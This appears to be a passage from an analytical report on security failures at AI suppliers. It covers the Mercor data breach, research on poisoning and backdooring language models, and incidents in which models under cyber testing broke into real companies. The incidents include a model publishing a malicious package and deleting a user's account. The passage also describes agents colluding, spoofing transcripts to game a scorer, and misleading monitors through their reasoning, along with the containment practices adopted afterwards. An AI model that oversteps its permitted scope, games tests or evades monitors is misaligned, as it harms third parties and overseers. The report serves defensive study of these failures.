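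It is unclear whether Meta's pause became permanent. Meta has ended its work with Mercor after a security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, but 茄子 described the work on 22 July as still paused. Both accounts conflict with Mercor's June statement that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months, unless Mercor was counting only its current customers or does not consider Meta a frontier lab.

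Mercor kept growing after losing Meta. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier and more than in the whole of 2025. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its value before the breach, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). The other laboratories may have decided that what was taken mattered little, or they may have needed Mercor's experts too much to leave. In either case, other training-data companies will not conclude from Mercor's results that a breach is ruinous.

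The laboratories supply nine-tenths of Mercor's revenue, so a few of them acting together could demand almost any security measure they were willing to pay for. Mercor says it has since audited all its software dependencies, begun replacing credentials regularly and hired outside testers to look for weaknesses. Replacing credentials regularly would have shortened the time the intruder had access. An audit helps only if Mercor also stops installing new releases automatically.

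Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. If it succeeds, it would hold instructions from competing American and Chinese laboratories, and a single intruder could expose both.

### A leak that needed no attacker

Similar information had already got out through carelessness in 2025. That July, Business Insider reported that Surge AI had left a document about its work for Anthropic open to anyone with the link. The document listed websites that workers could use as sources when helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models, and others that they had to avoid. The permitted sources included Bloomberg and Harvard University, and the forbidden ones included The New York Times and Reddit. Anthropic said that Surge had created the list and that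 Anthropic had not known about it.

People could read the Surge document without stealing a password or poisoning a software package. It was far smaller than the archive Lapsus$ claims to have, but it revealed something about how a laboratory's data was made. Better defences against hackers would not prevent this kind of exposure. A laboratory can't protect a document it doesn't know exists, and suppliers write many such documents because thousands of temporary workers need clear instructions that are easy to open.

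### Could a supplier's worker change the model?

Unlike theft, data poisoning (tampering with training data) could change the behaviour of a model that millions of people use. An attacker might use it to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, so ordinary testing may never reveal it.

Suppliers' workers are well placed to attempt this. During pretraining, a model learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning then shapes its behaviour with far smaller sets of examples and judgements, many of which come from companies like Mercor, so one worker contributes a much larger share of a fine-tuning set than one website does of the pretraining text.

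In October 2025, Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They tested whether an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model, as many researchers had assumed. If so, large models would be harder to poison, because they learn from more text. The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To the training text they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. They also varied the amount of clean text for the smaller models and trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

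One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size. The largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this gave it no protection. The researchers used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text for each parameter, so the 13-billion-parameter model read about 260 billion tokens. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens:

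420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For the smallest model, which was trained on about 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the text. Their share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model, and the attack still worked. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, which is more relevant to a supplier like Mercor.

This is strong evidence against the idea that size alone protects a model, but much weaker evidence that someone could sabotage a frontier model. The researchers deliberately chose a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy to teach and measure. A subtler behaviour, such as writing insecure code only in certain circumstances, might take many more examples. Frontier models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters, and the researchers did not know whether the pattern would continue at that scale.

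An outsider would also have to get the poisoned documents into a laboratory's training set, which is probably the hardest part. This is easier for a supplier's worker, whose job is to write training examples and who could write 250 short documents in a few weeks. Suppliers and laboratories can check that work, for instance by having several people grade the same answer and discarding grades that differ from the rest. Such checks are good at catching laziness but less reliable at catching a careful worker who wants to deceive the reviewer.

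Two studies from late 2026 give reason to doubt the obvious defences. In one of them, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety screening would stop harmful training data. As a stress test at Anthropic, they instructed a Claude model to write data that would pass the screen and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in ways its developers did not intend. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. A contractor would usually have fewer chances to practise against a laboratory's screen, so the result overstates the danger from one worker, but it does show that harmful data can pass the screen.

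The other obvious defence, mixing suspect data with plenty of good data, can backfire. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found in experiments on small models that adding clean data to poisoned data that did little by itself sometimes produced a working backdoor. This does not mean that clean data usually makes poisoning worse, but a laboratory can't assume that a supplier's bad examples are harmless because they are few. Souly and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a different method.

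Nobody has publicly reported tampering at Mercor. The company's statements describe an intruder who downloaded data but do not mention altered data. Lapsus$ also had little reason to change anything, since an extortion group makes money by announcing what it has taken, and sabotage depends on going unnoticed. Still, the intruder had access for up to a week, and Mercor has not said publicly whether it checked the training data for changes.

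A supplier can detect changes made by an intruder. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared 20 of its earlier releases with the original source code and confirmed that they matched. A data supplier could similarly record a digital fingerprint of each file when a worker submits it and check the fingerprint again on delivery. This would not expose a worker who submitted poisoned data, because the file would already be poisoned when its fingerprint was recorded. To find and remove such data, a laboratory has to test the trained model for unwanted behaviour, and it needs a record of who wrote each example so that it can remove one person's work and train again.

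## Irregular: one testing company and four laboratories

Laboratories hire outside companies to test their models as well as to supply training data. One tester, the Israeli company Irregular, checks whether new models can carry out cyberattacks. During Irregular's tests in the first half of 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into the systems of companies that had no part in the tests. Irregular has found no evidence that anyone breached its customers' systems or leaked their data, so this was a different kind of failure from the theft at Mercor.

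Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. Its staff look for ways to misuse models that are still in development, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026). Its earlier work covered OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The company is small, with about 35 employees in August 2026 by PitchBook's count and 50 in September by Nevo's. It would also be hard to replace. Globes, citing CNBC, lists it with METR and Apollo Research among the few organisations in the world that can run advanced cyber tests of AI models.

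### How the tests work

A capture-the-flag test is a hacking exercise. The testers build a network of machines around a made-up story, hide a piece of secret information (the flag) on one of them, and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. The model chooses its own method and works alone. It writes out some reasoning, issues a command, reads the result and decides what to try next. The Anthropic runs that went wrong each involved 10 to 34 hours of work, and one included more than 2,000 actions.

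Irregular's most advanced tests imitate whole attack campaigns. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which the model helps a malicious employee at a medium-sized company steal sensitive data from a production database. The model has to explore the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Before a model's release, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations on it and on at least one other model for comparison.

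The models take these tests without the filters that block hacking requests. Anthropic's models still had their safety training, so they were not "helpful-only" versions, but the sandbox was the main protection for the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) accepts that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained.

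### An open connection and a real company's name

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their models' instructions ruled out internet access. In fact, the machines in the test could reach the internet.

Another mistake was that the name Irregular invented for the target company matched a real company's domain. Irregular normally checks for this, but the domain was little known and the check missed it. The instructions also gave the target's addresses inside Irregular's own network, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed there. In a handful of runs it found the real company on the internet and attacked that instead. The real site lacked several common security measures, and Irregular says most frontier models could easily exploit it.

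The OpenAI case described earlier followed this pattern. The model also found credentials for the real site and used them to operate it, according to OpenAI.

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies. It got into the company with the matching name by guessing a password. In the other two cases, it searched the web for the name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories and used them, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Meta's model breached a company and changed its internal systems, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing a person familiar with the matter.

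### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic has published far more detail than the other three developers. It described three incidents in July and added a fourth in a longer assessment in September. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs in total.

Four of the runs were by Claude Opus 4.7, all against the company with the matching name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against its intended target without finding the flag. It then discovered the real company, downloaded its users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. Over the four runs, it collected credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

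Claude Mythos 5 took a less direct route. Inside the exercise, it found a document that told the fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the registry that had carried the poisoned LiteLLM releases in March, and wait for the target to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account and thought it needed a phone number to get one, so it tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Eventually it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked.

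PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials in the process, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost access to its target when the test environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model looked for the target elsewhere, scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's systems. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

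The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

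### Which of the models were unreleased

| Model | Unreleased during the test? | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early checkpoint | Yes | Treated the machines as part of the exercise |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Yes | Explained early signs away, then stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Probably | Recognised a real company and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Probably | Explained the signs away and carried on |
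| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Probably | Not published |
| OpenAI's model | Not known | Apparently took the site for part of the exercise |
| Google's Gemini | Not known | Stopped, according to Google |

Anthropic says all its incidents happened in evaluations it regularly runs before a release, which suggests that Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were still unreleased. This is uncertain because Irregular usually tests another model for comparison, and that model could already be public.

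Meta has not named its model. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Mann identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta released in July. Irregular tests models before release, so this one was probably not yet public when Irregular tested it. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* identifies OpenAI's model as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI names that model only in connection with a separate test by the UK government. Google has said only that its model was Gemini.

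### From January to September

The January run is the earliest known incident. Anthropic's other incidents began in April, and Google's happened in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places all of the incidents in May, which can't be right for Anthropic's. The problem probably lasted into June, because the internal research model's written reasoning refers to June 2026 as the date shown by the systems around it. Models could therefore reach the internet from Irregular's tests, at least some of the time, over about five months.

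On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face. Irregular was not involved, but the news prompted Anthropic to search its own records for anything similar. Events then moved quickly:

- On 23 July, Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day.
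- By 24 July, it had found three incidents.
- On 27 July, it told Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.
- On 29 July, Irregular notified OpenAI. Irregular says it told all the developers concerned in late July.
- On 30 July, Anthropic published its findings.
- On 4 August, OpenAI published its own.
- On 5 August, Meta confirmed its case, as Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported.
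- On 18 September, Google confirmed its three break-ins after the Wall Street Journal had reported them.

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. To work fast, the company used an AI agent to search the records, and the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for an independent investigation by METR, and found the January incident there. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs such as public internet addresses and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

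Google had known about its own incidents for about seven weeks before confirming them. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Willison (2026) quotes in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, Google did not think they warranted disclosure, because Gemini had done no harm and had ended each intrusion when it found that the company was real. Google did inform the three companies, but other customers of testing companies could also have used the warning, and guessing a stranger's password is arguably harmful in itself.

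Irregular also kept quiet. On 7 August a reporter asked whether any customers besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had the same problem, and a spokesperson declined to go into further details (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said it had already told Google by then. It may have owed Google confidentiality, but its silence kept the public count of affected laboratories at three until a newspaper found the fourth.

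### One issue or several?

Irregular says that the problem came from a single evaluation scenario and that all its customers' disclosures refer to the same underlying issue. Anthropic says that its first three incidents each had a different fictional scenario and that the fourth happened in another challenge in the same environment. The two accounts conflict unless Irregular counts several challenges as one scenario.

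Anthropic's version is more convincing because it includes details that a single scenario does not explain. The matching name accounts for the attacks by Opus 4.7, OpenAI's model and Gemini, but not for a missing Python package, a machine that shut down after 24 hours or two machines with the same address. The models also reached the internet in different ways. Opus 4.7 had a direct connection, Mythos 5 got access with credentials it found in the exercise, and the research model went through its target machines, which were online. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint later turned out to have used the same path as the research model.

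"One issue" is easier to defend if it means that Irregular's tests lacked a barrier around the whole environment. Such a barrier would have blocked all of these paths. Irregular's own account is compatible with this reading, since the company focuses on the matching name but attributes "most of the issues" to internet access controls.

It is less clear why the barrier was missing. Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular calls the access unintentional but also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. The two accounts would be consistent if Irregular's environment could run with or without a connection and the companies never agreed which these tests would use. Irregular's list of lessons includes documenting each test's setup and assumptions with the customer.

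According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Lahav later told a London audience that the isolation guards "were not set up as they were intended", and blamed human error and time pressure. He said Irregular had solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". The runs stretched over months, so he must have meant the day someone noticed. Bloomberg reports that Lahav had disclosed few technical details, and without them outsiders can't judge whether one change closed every path.

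### A supplier's mistake, or the models' behaviour?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay mainly in the test's setup and not in the model's conduct. Claude had been told that everything around it was a simulation, and it repeatedly said so in its written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also misbehaved. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

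The argument for blaming the setup is that none of these companies would have suffered a break-in if the environment had been offline. In a capture-the-flag test, testers instruct a model to attack and deliberately make the targets look realistic. Constantin concludes that one badly configured environment is a problem of managing suppliers, whereas four laboratories losing control of four models would have shown something about what the models can do. Irregular takes a similar view of the site with the matching name, and says the episode reveals nothing notable about any particular model.

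However, an open connection does not explain why some models used it so aggressively. Anthropic investigated this by rewinding a transcript to a chosen point, changing some of the evidence the model saw and letting it continue many times. Researchers added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package. The share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

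The model was better at recognizing signs of a real system when it had no task to finish. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original run's commands, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the original run, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and calls the willingness to press on despite possible harm recklessness. When researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

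Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that it was attacking a real company but carelessly assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Adding a record that showed the business was long established made almost no difference, and the model still acted against the site in about two-thirds of continuations. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and nearly all of that activity was limited to reading. A direct message from the operator refusing access cut it to zero.

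Later tests weakened the case for Anthropic's cautious suggestion in July that more advanced models might behave better. The research model's decision to stop had looked like the most encouraging result at the time. When researchers replayed the moment when the model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. But when they gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of losing its target. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint had tried to quit eight times in the original run. The use of the command and the checkpoint's attempts to quit both suggest that a working exit, which Anthropic's software failed to provide in January, would have prevented some of the harm.

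Anthropic also bears responsibility for its prompt, which did not say which systems were off limits. The company thinks a clear statement might have kept Claude off the internet, but its experiments suggest that the effect would be limited when a run is long. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own work followed the reminder. The full run had nearly 1,900 actions. In the UK government's separate test, models still went out of scope even though the prompt listed the systems that were off limits.

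Comparisons between models are the best evidence that the models' behaviour mattered. Researchers placed several Claude models at the point where Mythos 5 had chosen to publish its package. Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23% of trials, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. In a fuller simulation of a broken capture-the-flag test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and the two newer models did so in about a third. These percentages are rough, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and some models correctly judged that the setting was a simulation. Even so, the models acted very differently in the same circumstances, so the circumstances alone cannot explain what they did.

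Anthropic also identified a decision of its own that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It trained two versions of the model, one of them with exercises that reward accepting failure when a task is impossible. Employees found the version without those exercises more usable, and the company released it, which it now considers a mistake. The admission is credible because it was against Anthropic's interest, since the July explanation had put most of the blame on the setup of someone else's environment.

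The attacks therefore reached real companies because of the supplier's mistake, and the models' behaviour determined how far they went. Isolating the sandbox matters more for preventing a repeat of these incidents, because it takes little effort and would have worked whatever the models did. The models' behaviour will matter more if testers deliberately connect dangerous models to the internet, as Lahav thinks they sometimes should. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, also concluded that developers must train powerful models to act responsibly.

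In August, the office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that misconfigurations with sandbox partners are unacceptable when so much is at stake, and called for federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure.

### Why nobody noticed for months

Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. In that time it runs thousands of simulations. Each can produce a transcript of hundreds or thousands of steps, so people can read only a small sample of the transcripts.

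The break-ins were rare. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's first review gives a similar picture, with six affected runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, although that total may include tests by other companies. Suppose an engagement consists of 5,000 runs and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a break-in. Then:

chance of no break-in in the engagement = 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

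On these illustrative numbers, a laboratory that read all of its transcripts would more often than not find no break-in. Irregular adds that the break-ins usually came late, after hundreds of turns, so a reviewer who read only the beginning would miss them. That was true of Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 was on the real internet by its 30th action and had settled on its plan before the 70th.

Ordinary security alarms don't help detect these incidents, because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design. Anthropic later ran the filters from its public models over the actions in three of the incidents. The filters flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet, so an alarm based on them would go off in every successful test.

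A model's written reasoning can stop a more selective monitor from raising the alarm. An Anthropic system that reads transcripts afterwards for sabotage and unusual recklessness flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the commands and their results, it flagged about half.

These difficulties apply to finding an attack on a real company among thousands of attacks on fake ones, but the open connection should have been much easier to find. In a sealed environment, any successful connection to the public internet is a fault, whatever the model does with it. A tester can check for one before the first run by trying to load an ordinary website from every machine. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet paths in advance and watching the logs live would have helped find the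 problem sooner. Experts interviewed by CNBC and cited by Globes also thought that monitoring could have caught the connection in time to stop the tests.

Such a check only works if everyone knows which tests should be offline. Irregular runs some tests with an internet connection and some without, so internet traffic was not suspicious in itself. Spotting a connection that should not have existed would have required a reliable record of each test's intended settings, and the two companies' misunderstanding suggests that nobody had one.

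### Four customers, one mistake

A respected outside tester gives a laboratory a second opinion on its models, but laboratories that hire the same tester are all exposed to the same mistakes. The four that hired Irregular had separate staff, models and security teams, but these didn't help because all four relied on Irregular's environment being closed.

Models from different laboratories also seem to have hit some of the same victims. Irregular says that models from several customers attacked the domain with the matching name. When Opus 4.7 broke in, it found accounts left by earlier intruders, with names such as "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects that other AI instances created them. Those instances may have been other runs of Claude, but some could have been a competitor's model. A little-known website may therefore have been attacked repeatedly by some of the world's most capable AI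 systems, and the companies responsible did not know it was happening.

The January run was the first known warning. If anyone had spotted it, Irregular could have closed the connection for all its customers before the break-ins of April and May. But the evidence was in Anthropic's transcripts, which OpenAI, Google and Meta could not see. Laboratories have good reason not to show each other transcripts, which reveal what an unreleased model can do. Irregular was the only party that worked with all four. With 5,000 runs for each of four customers, the same rate of 1 in 10,000 gives an 86% chance of at least one break-in across all four, compared with 39% for a single customer. A tester that checks its runs is therefore more likely to notice a rare fault than any one of its customers.

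Sharing a tester also helped the warning spread once somebody had noticed the problem. Irregular passed the warning to OpenAI two days after receiving it from Anthropic. According to Calcalist, Meta learned of its own incident only because Irregular told it. If each laboratory had used a different tester, three of them might not have checked for months. Irregular now wants organisations to agree in advance on a framework for sharing evidence such as transcripts.

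A customer also depends on its tester's records to find out later whether a fault affected its results. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that contracts should let customers ask this months later, and that each evaluation should leave a record, like those engineers keep for software releases, of which version ran, how it was configured, who approved it and what changed. This seems a modest demand. Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts partly because there was no list of the runs that had been online.

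Nevo said that no customers had left Irregular after the incidents and that some wanted to deepen their work with it, according to Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI and Anthropic also confirmed in August that they were still working with Irregular. Staying may be reasonable, since a company that has just made this mistake is unlikely to repeat it soon. Customers also stay because they have few alternatives. A laboratory could divide its tests among several companies, so that one bad environment affects only some of the tests. But each extra company would need access to the unreleased model with its safeguards reduced, which would give attackers another place to steal that access.

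## New conditions for outside testers, and testers placed inside the laboratory

In response to the break-ins, developers set stricter conditions for companies that test models on their own machines. Developers also brought some testers into their offices, where the model and its keys can stay on the developer's equipment. Anthropic has done both.

### Anthropic's conditions

After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models. It resumed them under practices it published on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company admitted that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The practices add more layers, so that one wrong setting should no longer be enough to let a model reach a third party's website.

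By default, cyber tests should run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection should be to the model's own API, which the test needs because the model runs on other machines. Irregular's tests lacked this barrier. Some tests will be exceptions, such as the realistic attack simulations for which Irregular wants controlled internet access. In such cases, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope. That is much harder to verify than whether a connection is closed. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected a test to the internet in July, and its security monitoring detected the problem three days after the evaluation began. The institute then contained it within about an hour.

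Testers should also keep their API keys outside the sandbox. A model under test can often read whatever is on the machine it works from, and so can anyone who takes over that machine. METR lost its key in March in much the same way. This precaution takes little effort, because a separate program outside the sandbox can add the key to each request as it leaves. The agent then never holds the key, so it can't reveal it.

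Before every evaluation, the tester should verify that the sandbox is set up as intended. This addresses the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The tester should also have the model look for weaknesses, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The escape attempt is meant to find unknown flaws, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack in July.

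Anthropic would like testers to spend a long time on these escape attempts, because an evaluation of thousands of runs gives a model thousands of chances to find a flaw. Irregular's short deadlines leave little time for this, and Anthropic's practices set no minimum time for the preparation. A tester in a hurry will be tempted to shorten this step because it is the only one that produces no results for the customer.

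Testers should confirm that each task is solvable in principle, because a model with an impossible task often looks for another way to finish. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

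However, in two of Anthropic's four incidents, the target became unreachable partway through the run, which a check beforehand would miss. Anthropic's later experiments showed that a command letting the model give up without penalty would help in such cases, but the August practices don't require one.

Every prompt should list the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence may be false, which would give the model reason to believe that any website it reaches is simulated. The instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, although the model may soon stop following it, as Anthropic's experiments with reminders showed.

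The last practice is live monitoring of the model's thinking, actions and network traffic. Anthropic had previously monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The new monitor must be given the scope of the exercise, end any run that goes outside it and alert a person. With a list of permitted addresses, it can ignore attacks on those and react to everything else, which solves much of the problem with ordinary alarms. It would be sensible to have one monitor without access to the model's thinking, since Mythos 5's reasoning had misled the Anthropic system that read it.

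### Who has to follow them, and who checks

The practices apply to organisations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, when they use their own sandboxes, agents or harnesses (the software that runs a model through a test). Customers using safeguarded models such as Fable 5 are exempt. Partners that use Mythos 5 for defensive work also have a model without cyber safeguards, but in August Anthropic was still developing rules for them. The data-labelling vendors, whose workers gained access to Mythos Preview in April, do a different kind of work, so the practices don't cover them.

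Anthropic asked the testers to commit to the practices. It describes no inspection of their sandboxes and no penalty for breaking the commitment, so checking is left to the testers themselves. METR (2026), for example, ran an initial scan of its own evaluations in August and found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party. But a tester's own assurance is limited evidence, since Irregular would presumably also have said in June that its sandbox was closed.

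Anthropic can enforce the rules by refusing a careless tester the next model and by searching the transcripts it holds for commands sent to public internet addresses. It found all four of its incidents in its own records, so a routine search during each evaluation would be a fairly easy way to check whether the sandbox was sealed.

### OpenAI's review and Irregular's white paper

On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review its approach to third-party testing in the coming weeks. The review would cover how the company identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope and decides on requests for internet access or lower safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stopping a run, and establish how testers should report incidents. The reporting rules would be a useful addition because Anthropic's published practices require the monitor to alert a person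 but don't set out which other laboratories a tester should warn, or how quickly.

Irregular promised an open white paper on testing practices, including standards for internet access, and OpenAI said it looked forward to contributing. Irregular also wants to recheck the invented names in a test before each run, a step missing from Anthropic's list, because someone may have registered a matching domain since the last run. A match is harmless in a sealed sandbox, but in a test with internet access the recheck could prevent another attack on a real company.

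Only Anthropic's list is detailed enough for an engineer to follow. OpenAI's August post lists topics, and Irregular's post is mostly a plan. OpenAI also set out principles for outside assessment in September, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, but they cover scope, access, conflicts of interest and control of findings, and would not help with sealing a sandbox.

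A common standard would be better than a separate list of conditions from each laboratory. A tester with different rules for each of four customers has to remember which settings belong to which test, and confusion about settings left Irregular's environment open.

### Testing on the developer's premises

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works at the developer with nearly the same access as an employee. The security advantage is that the assessor can study sensitive material without taking a copy away.

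METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tried a strict version at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site and that the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this.

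Someone who broke into METR's office would have found none of the material from that exercise. This is a benefit because attackers target METR. In May, two months after the theft of its key, METR noticed attackers systematically probing its public systems. They tried to get internal data through an endpoint (an address where software accepts requests) that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR called both this incident and the key theft near-misses.

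The disadvantage was that OpenAI controlled what the public learned. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the researchers agreed to publish only a broad summary. The company could redact that summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best example so far of what outsiders can learn on a developer's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original reasoning.

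The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software repository. About 700 of these joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had described the goal as stealing the test's solutions, but according to METR, the agents had already worked out how to generate the flags they were supposed to capture. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags. They also experimented with falsifying their transcripts, and about 7% of those METR evaluated contained some successful spoofing.

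What a developer should do next depends on the motive, since hiding the answers more carefully would not have deterred agents that already had them. Because of the spoofing, outside testers should record network traffic from outside the sandbox, where the model can't edit the logs.

The return visits mattered as much as the initial access. OpenAI had planned for two days of access. The investigators' first report raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and their second pointed out that the data was incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was an agent's name. Investigators who had simply been sent one batch of files might well have published the mistake.

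OpenAI chose the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July, which was a serious limit because they excluded earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. By OpenAI's account, agents read 956 stored secrets and took over active evaluation systems on 19 July. noze points out that nobody has independently investigated that phase.

Three people also did not have time to read all 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

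For a full investigation, METR wants to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. It thinks this could take weeks or months.

METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and METR acknowledged that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell how the report would have differed without this concern.

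Anthropic also planned an independent METR review of its own incidents, and the preparations alone were useful, since they turned up the January break-in.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

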